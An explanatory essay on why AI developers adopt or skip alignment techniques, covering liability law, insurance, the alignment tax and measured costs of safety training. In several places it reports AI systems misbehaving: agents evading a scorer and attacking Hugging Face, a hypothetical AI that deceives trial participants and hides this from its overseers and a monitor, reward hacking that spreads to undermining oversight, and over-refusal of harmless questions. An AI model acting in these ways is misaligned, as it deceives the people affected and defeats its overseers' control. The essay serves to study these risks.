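The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the pessimists. Many of OpenAI's agents believed the scorer would catch cheating and looked for a way around it instead of solving their tasks honestly. But they did this during a test, not as a result of training against cheating, so the attack can't establish what such training does.

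Some techniques don't depend on catching the fault. Shah's team, for example, scores each step separately to counter easy tests. A developer that wanted to reduce hidden misalignment would have good reason to use such techniques. But its customers could not see the benefit, and its own experts might disagree about whether there was one.

Shah thought this lack of clear evidence would affect adoption. He told 80,000 Hours that if somebody found a technique with something close to a mathematical proof that it worked, he would feel fairly good about getting everyone to use it, as long as it wasn't incredibly costly. But he didn't expect anyone to find one, and he expected experts to go on disagreeing about which techniques work best. He found it plausible that a company building a dangerously powerful system would choose a worse method even if a better one was cheaper to run.

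## How far a company's loss falls short of society's

A fault that customers never notice doesn't reduce a developer's sales, but if it leads to a catastrophe, the developer could lose the whole company. This private loss can be many times smaller than the social loss, which is the total harm to everyone, including the developer.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe caused by its AI system would wipe out that value and cost society $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. An alignment technique would cut the probability of the catastrophe by half a percentage point, from 2% to 1.5%. The technique is then worth $5 billion to the company (0.005 × $1 trillion) and $500 billion to society (0.005 × $100 trillion).

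If the technique costs $1 billion, the company adopts it without being told to and comes out $4 billion ahead. Everyone else gets $495 billion worth of protection for free. But if the only way to get the same protection is to delay a new model for months, at a cost of $50 billion, the company refuses because the protection is worth only $5 billion to it, even though society would have gained a net $450 billion.

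As with the fireworks factory, a company with a large stake of its own adopts cheap measures but not costly ones. In this example, it turns down everything that costs between $5 billion and $500 billion, though all of it would be worth doing for society. Doubling the company's value would only raise the most it would pay to $10 billion. A $1 trillion company would need the $50 billion delay to cut the probability by five percentage points to justify the cost, while society would need a cut of only a twentieth of a point.

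The gap closes only for disasters small enough that courts can make the company pay for all of the damage.

### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

The company's loss stops at $1 trillion because a company that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and its victims and other creditors share what is left. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but not their houses or savings. This lets people invest in companies they don't run, but it also means that nobody compensates the victims for the rest of the damage.

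Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed the precautions taken by parties that are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000 of harm, because either would take everything. In Shavell's business example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

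In the model, the best level of care x is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × l

where x is measured by its cost, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and l is the harm. A party with assets y smaller than l, and no particular dislike of risk, minimises x + p(x) × y instead. If y is low enough, it takes no care at all. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, adds a qualification: people who dislike risk may take more care when they could lose everything than some richer people who could afford to pay for the harm.

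The legal rule also affects whether a precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law expects. Suppose the person with $30,000 can spend $2,000 on a precaution that lowers the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 7%. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $3,000 of harm on average. Under strict liability, it saves the person only 3% of $30,000, or $900, so they don't buy it. Under a negligence rule, it removes the whole 10% chance of having to pay, which saves them 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so they buy it.

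This suggests that a negligence rule could lead a developer to take some precautions that its own potential losses would not justify. But a court applying the rule has to know what proper care is. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, so a court could at most require what careful developers already do.

### What extinction adds

If everyone dies, the company's executives and owners die too, and limited liability doesn't protect them from that. Economists value small risks of death by what people will pay to avoid them. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use similar figures. It applies to small risks and is not a price at which anyone would agree to be killed.

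At this rate, half a percentage point off the risk of dying is worth $50,000 to one person. If fifty executives and major owners run the trillion-dollar company, counting the reduced risk to their lives adds $2.5 million to the $5 billion the technique was already worth. Rich people will pay more for safety, but even if each of the fifty valued their life at $1 billion, this would add only $250 million, and the company would still refuse the $50 billion delay.

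That calculation treats the company's money as the executives' own, which it mostly isn't. An executive who owns a thousandth of a percent of the shares would lose $500,000 from the delay and gain back $50,000 because her shares would be less risky. If she values her own life at more than $90 million, she is better off with the delay. Fear of death could make some executives more cautious than their shareholders would like, unless they also expect to gain personally from faster AI.

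This calculation still leaves out the rest of humanity. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, and half a percentage point of that is $400 trillion. People in poor countries can't pay as much for safety, so economists often use lower figures for them. At an average of $1 million per life, the technique would still be worth $40 trillion, thousands of times what it is worth to the company and the fifty people who run it.

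Even this leaves out future generations, who can't pay for anything. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if people never come to exist, but if it is, the gap between the company's loss and society's is much wider. But executives may care about their children or about strangers, and so count some of these losses themselves. That would raise the developer's own stake by an amount that can't be found on a balance sheet.

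A person who would die in the catastrophe stands to lose everything, but can still have less reason for caution than society has. People often risk their lives for small gains, as when a driver speeds to save ten minutes and accepts a tiny chance of death. A selfish bus driver would drive the same way with fifty passengers as with none, because his own life is worth the same to him in both cases, even though crashing the full bus would kill fifty-one people.

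When the risk is large, a company's own expected loss is enough reason for it to adopt a safety technique. If its leaders believed that the delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the delay would be worth $100 billion to the company alone, and they would accept it.

### Why a tax on the harm may not close the gap

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In the model, a developer sells an algorithm to N households, and each licence does the same expected harm, h, to every household and to the developer. The developer sells if the price is at least h, but society gains only if the price is at least (N + 1) × h.

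With 999 households and a price of $1,000, for instance, the developer sells as long as each licence does it less than $1,000 of harm. Society gains only if that harm is below $1, because the developer and all 999 households each suffer it. If the harm to each is between $1 and $1,000, the developer sells an algorithm that does more harm than good, even though it suffers as much as anyone else.

The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. The regulator could wait until harm occurs and then charge the developer for it. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer can pay any charge and agrees with the regulator about the risks.

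The first condition fails under limited liability. Guerreiro and colleagues cap the tax at the developer's sales revenue. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from an algorithm that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so it expects to pay $100 million and releases the algorithm.

The second fails when developers and society disagree about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in a revised *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of harm is 0.01%, its expected liability is $500 million even with no cap, and it still releases. A developer that sees no risk at all would ignore the tax.

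Charging for expected harm before release works better, because the developer has to pay regardless of how much harm it expects. For the final decision to release, a tax based on the regulator's own estimate leaves out only the developer's underestimate of the harm to itself, which is tiny in a large population. But an optimistic developer will still test the algorithm on too many people before that decision, because it expects good results. To correct this, the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, and the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to get a lower tax.

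Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a rule over a tax. The regulator limits the size of the test, then approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. In the revised model, this rule gives the best possible outcome, even under limited liability. But that model assumes the algorithm already exists. In the earlier version, the developer also chose how far to depart from existing technology, and under the same kind of rule it could choose a design that was too risky.

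In both versions, the regulator can withdraw the algorithm after the first period, and withdrawal ends the harm. These assumptions fit a chatbot that spreads false information, but not a system that behaves well in tests until it is strong enough to resist withdrawal.

### Charging for near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts would no longer be working. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he therefore proposes that courts charge developers for disasters that haven't happened. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could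 easily have done far more.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

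The proposal is appealing because the developer can pay $2 billion, but that sum is right only if near misses reliably happen and reach court. If a system this dangerous led to a lawsuit only one time in ten, its developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten to compensate, but the rarer the near misses, the larger the award would have to be, until the company again couldn't pay it. Weil concedes that the approach works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with such warnings.

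Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms that warn of a catastrophe without preventing the catastrophe itself, much as training can remove the faults that reviewers catch and leave the rest. Weil acknowledged this danger in a forum discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm is tied to the large risk, so that the developer saves most by reducing both.

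American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules, and prefers legislation because developers would know them in advance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts the change would be so easy, since it would affect all of American injury law and might be unconstitutional.

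Trout also expects courts to estimate catastrophic risk erratically, so developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Weil replies that a regulator has to estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study an actual failure. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that the estimates will be poor, but it does less to answer the concern about lawyers, because a developer facing a $2 billion award has a lot to gain by disputing a probability that nobody can check.

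The attack on Hugging Face looks like a good candidate for Weil's approach, since misaligned agents did limited damage to a real company. But somebody has to ask a court for the money, and neither Hugging Face nor the non-profit suing OpenAI is doing so.

### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. A developer could release a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money instead. Developers would therefore pay for the risk upfront, and an optimistic developer would have to convince a more cautious insurer or investor.

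Few judgment-proof companies would buy this much cover voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium covers harm they would never have had to pay for. Compulsory insurance solves that problem, but it can weaken the customer's reason to take care. If the insurer can see how careful the customer is and sets the premium accordingly, the customer takes the right amount of care. If it can't, a fully insured customer in Shavell's model takes no care at all, because the insurer pays for all the harm. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but it would struggle to check whether a developer has removed hidden misalignment.

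The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* objects that much of this cover would duplicate what victims already have, such as health insurance, and that customers would pay for it through higher prices. On this view, strict liability could leave the public worse off even if it made AI safer. The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and weaker for catastrophes such as the collapse of a country, which health insurance does not cover.

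In 2025 and 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks. Three large American insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard business policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 American insurers gained access to standard wording that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

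Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, not to AI developers. The exclusions could still affect developers, because a business that has to bear its own AI losses has more reason to pay for a reliable model.

Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims on the same day, aicentral reports. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year, and customers who all use the same few models may well have accidents at the same time.

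Developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as Weil's plan would need. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That is a twenty-thousandth of the value of the hypothetical trillion-dollar company. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business gives him an interest in describing a large unmet demand, but the low limits on existing policies support his account.

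The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 prompted insurers including QBE and Beazley to review whether an AI agent counts as an attacker under policies written with human hackers in mind, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. For example, an agent given access to a company's network to fix security flaws might expose private data without breaking in. Insurers have few past claims to use in pricing this risk.

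Some in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. Trout proposes a version in which developers of the largest models would have to pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely they are. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a method meant to reward honesty. The government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, so the developer would gain nothing by playing down the risk. The fees would help pay for safety research.

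A government can't compensate anyone after extinction either, as Trout acknowledges. But the fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risk, because they would pay it before any disaster. In the trillion-dollar example, cutting the fee by $495 billion if the developer accepted the delay would make the delay worth its $50 billion cost. A company worth $1 trillion couldn't easily pay a fee that large, so in practice the government would be deciding whether the company could train the model at all.

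## The alignment tax and the decision to adopt

The alignment tax is the extra resources and lost performance involved in building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one for the same job. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI and reasoning, counts money, developers' time and computing among those resources. It describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system works just as well, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes everything useful about the system, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and none at all. Real systems probably fall in between.

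The alignment tax makes up most of C, the cost side of the adoption condition. Many alignment researchers try to reduce the tax until developers would willingly accept it. They assume that its size largely determines whether developers adopt a technique without a mandate.

### Yudkowsky's estimate and Christiano's two routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated the alignment tax before the term was common. His *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing power. One hurries where it can but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success, while the other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

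Nobody had built either system, so Yudkowsky argued from other kinds of engineering. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because they can't repair it after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He also argued that the careful project would be slower because its programmers would have to build monitoring tools, review each proposed improvement for danger, and wait for people to approve the system's most important actions. These comparisons are good evidence that safety takes extra time, but weak evidence about whether the figure should be 50%, 5% or 500%.

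The usual definition of the alignment tax comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2020 talk *Current Work in AI Alignment*, which Shah summarised in his Alignment Newsletter. Christiano described the tax as what developers lose by insisting on releasing only aligned systems, and saw two ways to deal with it.

One approach is to get developers to accept the alignment tax. People can persuade the leaders of AI companies to care about alignment, or arrange agreements that make it easier for rivals to accept the tax together. Christiano's example was OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with and start helping a careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. If a rival did stop competing, the leading project could take longer. A mandate also fits this approach, because it requires developers to accept the tax without reducing it.

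The other way is to reduce the tax through technical research. Researchers can improve the algorithms they already know how to align until those compete with the best, or they can find ways to align the best ones. Christiano worked on the second approach. Ideally, a method would work for a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning, so that any later improvement to the class would automatically improve the aligned version. Without such a method, researchers might have to start again with every new algorithm, and careless developers could use each one before researchers had learned to align it.

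### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the time of ChatGPT's release. His main example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. The first InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss, but not all, by mixing some of the original training text into the later training. Leike suggested measuring this tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to answer as well as the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers to a tenth of the questions, the tax is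 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first answer as extra.)

A development tax is the expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate its answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that expense would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller, so it could be a much smaller share of a bigger model's cost.

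A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a capable model and having a version aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code to produce a fairly good model within three months. He warned that the shorter delay might not last, because more capable models will eventually need different techniques.

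All three taxes discourage adoption even if a developer has no rivals. Customers pay less for a worse model, a high development cost puts off investors, and each day of delay loses income from people who would have paid for the unaligned version. But Leike thought competition made performance taxes especially hard to bear. Companies that build on a developer's model can easily switch to another, so a tax of even 10% might eventually lose the developer many customers. He noted that OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and that more people used the rivals. As he said, this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

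A developer can tolerate a far higher performance tax on a system that it doesn't sell. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research for their own developer. If the research for each new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well accept. A delay would still be a problem, because the next model might be ready before the research meant to make it safe.

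### Who else pays, and how often

How much an alignment tax hurts a developer also depends on whether it applies once or with every use of the system, and on whether it applies to rivals too.

Suppose two developers each charge $1.00 for a task that costs them 90 cents in computing, and a monitoring program would add 5 cents per task. If both use it, both can raise their price to $1.05, because customers have no cheaper alternative. If only one uses it, that developer must either charge more than its rival or keep its price and lose half its profit on every task. The program costs 5 cents either way, but C in the adoption condition is larger when only one developer uses it, because C includes business lost to rivals.

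Suppose a developer can instead spend $50 million once on a training method that adds nothing to the cost of each task. That works out to half a cent per task over ten billion tasks, but 5 cents over one billion, so a large developer can absorb a one-off cost more easily than a small one. The large developer also doesn't need to raise its price to cover this cost, because the money is spent whether or not it wins the next customer.

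At least within one country, a mandate can make every developer pay a cost that would put one developer at a disadvantage if it paid alone. A company that would refuse to pay the 5 cents alone might therefore support a law requiring everyone to pay.

### The highest tax a developer will pay

The adoption condition puts a limit on the tax. A developer adopts a technique if

C < Δp × L × w + G

so the right-hand side is the highest tax it will pay. In the first section's invented example, the limit was $300 million for a developer that gave the loss its full weight.

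Leike's three taxes all count towards that limit. Ignoring customers lost to rivals, one can add them up as

C = D + T × R + d × v

Here D is the development tax, T the performance tax as a fraction, R what the developer will spend on running the model over its lifetime, d the days of delay and v the profit lost per day. Suppose R is $6 billion and v is $10 million. A technique that costs $100 million to develop, needs 2% more computing and delays release by five days costs $270 million in total, and the developer adopts it. With a nine-day delay, the total is $310 million and the developer doesn't adopt it.

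This is the best argument for the view that the tax determines adoption, but it requires every term on the right-hand side to be fixed, and a fixed stake holds only L constant. If the other terms were also fixed, a developer's decision would depend only on the tax, and researchers who lowered the tax enough would get their technique adopted. But techniques differ in how much they reduce the risk and how much they earn, and leaders differ in how seriously they take the danger.

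### Cheap techniques that go unused

In 2021 a forum user asked Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on alignment techniques, to explain a hypothetical failure in 2035. In this scenario, Redwood has built tools that make the best models far safer with hardly any loss of performance, but the richest developers don't use them enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, gave a simple model of adoption in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021). In this model, a company uses reliable alignment techniques if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from its leaders, employees, investors, customers or regulators.

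A safety technique can be very inconvenient to adopt even if the aligned system is just as good and no more expensive to train. Shlegeris imagined a technique that required programmers to write their training code in Haskell, a language less prone to bugs than Python. The new code might work equally well, but the existing machine-learning tools are in Python, and nobody would want to do the work of replacing them. Other techniques might need skills that the company lacks. He had the impression that machine-learning researchers dislike dealing with the people who rate a model's answers, and so underuse techniques that depend on them. A technique might also require independent critics inside the company whose warnings the leaders take seriously.

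Shlegeris distinguished three ways the imagined failure could happen. The technique may have been easy to use, but the company faced almost no pressure and "they just didn't care". The company may have cared somewhat but found the technique too inconvenient. Or the technique may have made the system uncompetitive, in which case even strong pressure might not have been enough. Shlegeris thought that much of the point of Redwood's work was to reduce the inconvenience. Elsewhere in the session he guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk of an AI accident came from cases where researchers had more or less solved alignment in time but the companies didn't use the solution.

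He would have been surprised if a company didn't care, since he believed that people could persuade nearly any existing developer to take fairly easy steps. But he was partly counting on the effective altruism movement, which includes many people and donors who worry about AI, to spend heavily on that persuasion. That is different from a developer adopting safety techniques to avoid its own losses. When the same user asked whether any historical examples informed his views on governance and coordination, he said he didn't have a good answer.

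The leaders may also feel no pressure to adopt a technique because they don't believe in the danger. Then w is zero, and reducing an already small alignment tax doesn't help, because they expect no benefit from the technique.

Even people who believe misalignment is dangerous may doubt that a particular safety technique helps. Shah told 80,000 Hours that two or three years before the interview, many people liked the idea of training models on more text about alignment research, so that the models could help with it. By the time he spoke, expert opinion had almost reversed, and people preferred to filter such text out. They worried that a model might learn to imitate the malicious AI systems it read about, or learn how to evade its developer's safety measures. The experts' estimate of Δp had gone from positive to negative for reasons unrelated to cost.

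Microsoft may have left an available safety technique unused in its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies to users. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023) that Microsoft could apparently have made the chatbot less blatantly misaligned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. The technique's alignment tax was known, and OpenAI had already used it on ChatGPT. But outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft found the technique too inconvenient, was in too much of a hurry, or didn't expect the problem.

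The theory can predict adoption only if someone measures the tax before the developer decides. If every inconvenience and doubt counts as part of the tax, then a developer that refuses a technique has always found the tax too high, and no refusal can count against the theory.

### Expensive techniques that developers pay for

OpenAI adopted the alignment technique behind InstructGPT even though it was expensive. Leike estimates that the work took nine months and cost up to a fifth as much as developing GPT-3. But people found the original model hard to use because it just continued whatever text they gave it, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar size. The commercial gain, G, was large enough to justify a heavy development tax. NASA similarly pays for expensive software because a spacecraft with a serious bug may be useless.

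*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* generalises this point by treating safety and alignment as capabilities of an AI system that become more critical as the stakes of its use rise. If that is right, developers will spend heavily on alignment as they move into medicine or banking. Guest and colleagues agreed that companies already have strong incentives to do alignment work that makes their systems more useful. They therefore advised governments and charities to fund work that mainly reduces risk, because funding other work might only replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

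Examples like InstructGPT also show a problem with defining the tax, because its size depends on which alternative the aligned model is compared with. The unaligned alternative to InstructGPT was a model that few customers wanted, so comparing the two makes alignment look profitable. A developer deciding whether to adopt a further technique could instead sell a model aligned just well enough to please customers. The tax on turning that model into one without hidden misalignment could be high, even if the earlier steps were very profitable.

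A safety technique can increase the danger to everyone else by making a product safe enough for its developer to sell. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. When a system is very unsafe, its developer withholds it out of self-interest. When it is very safe, releasing it is good for nearly everyone. Between these levels, the developer wants to release the system even though it is still too unsafe for society.

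Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and bring customers another $40 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost the developer $1 trillion and society as a whole $100 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 3%, the developer expects to lose $30 billion and doesn't release the system. If an alignment technique cuts the chance to 0.5%, the developer's expected loss falls to $5 billion, so it releases the system and would pay up to $5 billion for the technique. Society gains $50 billion but takes on an expected loss of $500 billion from a system that would not have been released without the technique. Release would be worthwhile for society only if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.05%.

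Guest and colleagues suggested licences, so that a regulator could block a release that the developer wants but society shouldn't accept. They did not conclude that people should stop working on alignment. They also assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately. A developer that underestimates the risk could enter the valley without knowing.

### Two techniques at the same price

Suppose two techniques each cost $100 million. One stops a model from making up figures that customers would notice, and brings in $150 million of extra business. The other does nothing customers can see, but it lowers the chance of a disaster over the next year that would cost the developer $300 billion. The chance falls from 0.3% to 0.25%, which reduces the expected loss by $150 million, so a developer that gives the loss its full weight adopts both techniques. If its leaders give the loss half weight,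 the second technique is worth only $75 million to them and they turn it down.

Experience will do little to correct them. After a year, the developer can tell from its sales whether the first technique worked. But the chance of a year without disaster was 99.7% without the second technique and 99.75% with it, so getting through the year without one is almost no evidence of whether that technique worked.

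A company may pass over the second technique even when the technique's benefit exceeds its cost. As Shah said of Gemini, a company can make only a few safety changes to a model at a time. A technique with a net benefit of $50 million may have to wait behind a change with a net benefit of $60 million, then compete with a new list of changes for the next model. Lowering the tax helps because it raises the technique's net benefit, which can move it up the list.

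The size of the tax therefore matters most when customers can't see a technique's benefits and a company's leaders already believe that the danger is real and that the technique works. In that case, cutting the cost from $200 million to $100 million could easily change the decision. The same cut matters much less if the leaders believe neither, or if the product wouldn't sell without the technique. Predicting adoption also requires knowing how much the technique would earn, how much developers think it reduces the risk, and whether rivals will bear the same cost.

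Adoption also depends on who would do the work. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on the technical steps developers take to make AI systems safe. A technique that nobody on the product team has time to build may still get into the model if a safety team builds it, tests it and shows that it damages nothing else. Two companies facing the same tax could therefore make different decisions because only one has such a team.

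## What alignment techniques have cost in practice

Some of the earliest measurements come from training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. It lowered some test scores, though OpenAI recovered most of that loss. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also describes a negative performance tax. Human raters significantly preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few examples to imitate. The smaller model also costs far less to run. The comparison doesn't count legitimate requests that a safety-trained model refuses.

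Anthropic's research in 2021 and 2022 found that the performance loss from alignment techniques shrank or reversed as models grew. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, a post by AE Studio, which does alignment research, quotes Anthropic's 2022 statement that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models". Later measurements are less encouraging.

### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

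A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two sets of training data, one with a short stock line of reasoning before each refusal and another, called SafeChain, with long reasoning. They tested the model on mathematics, science and 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training data.

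| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but they reduced its reasoning ability by more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. Of two other models trained with SafeChain, one lost a single point on the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. The other lost 8 points and became no safer.

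These are performance taxes. The development tax was tiny. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so a developer that considered only the computing bill would have thought the technique almost free.

Huang and colleagues did all of the safety training after the reasoning training and concluded that a trade-off seems unavoidable in that order. Other researchers have since tried to avoid the trade-off. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training.

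Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead train on safety and reasoning problems together. Each training step makes a small change to the model's weights. If the change that would improve safety would also damage reasoning, they remove the damaging part:

s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) × r, whenever s · r is negative

Here s is the change that improves safety and r is the change that improves reasoning. The product s · r is negative when the two conflict. Suppose s is (3, −1) and r is (0, 2). Then s · r is −2 and |r|² is 4, so s′ is (3, 0). The method keeps the 3, which doesn't affect reasoning, and drops the −1, which would harm it. The protection is approximate because small harms can still add up over many steps.

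Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the tax. The average score across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a model with 7 billion weights and rose slightly for one with 14 billion. Scores on some individual tests changed more. The smaller model's score on one coding test, for example, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights scored 1.3 points lower on a test of general knowledge.

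Sun and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they gave the 7-billion-weight model harmless questions that look harmful. It refused 4.7% of them before the safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless questions to the training brought this down to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The reasoning scores above seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores are identical. These refusals are a performance tax because customers get no answer, but a mathematics test can't measure them.

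The developer bears this cost, although refusing harmful requests mostly protects outsiders, as with fraud.

### Stopping reward hacking from spreading

Reward hacking is when a system gets its reward without doing the job. In Shah's example, a system wrote easy tests for its own code. Researchers have found that a model that learns to reward hack can also start misbehaving in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious people or trying to undermine oversight.

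A model that learns to cheat on training tasks can also learn to misbehave in general. A developer can prevent this by fixing every task that allows cheating, but finding all the loopholes takes work. Inoculation prompting takes much less work. During training, the developer adds an instruction saying that cheating is acceptable on this task. The model still learns to cheat, but because the instruction allowed it, the model is less likely to learn to misbehave in general.

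Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat without the extra instruction also became more misaligned on other tests, while those that learned to cheat with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried a more laborious method. Before the coding training, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, so the method appeared to work. But after the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models given neither treatment.

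Inoculation prompting seems to reduce performance very little. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found no significant difference on two tests of knowledge and reasoning between models trained with the extra instruction and models trained without it. Another 2025 paper with the same main title tested the method on a small model trained only on examples of cheating. With two of the four instructions tried, the model was better at coding after training than before. It could apparently still learn the programming language and how to follow instructions from the bad examples.

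The benefit is less certain than the cost. Jose and Stastny note that the extra instruction can speed up reward hacking itself, and that another team found no measurable benefit on its models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the instruction used in training, even if the prompt meant the opposite.

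Another cheap remedy, mixing good training examples with the bad ones, had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they asked for answers in a code-like format, a problem that a developer running only the standard tests would have missed.

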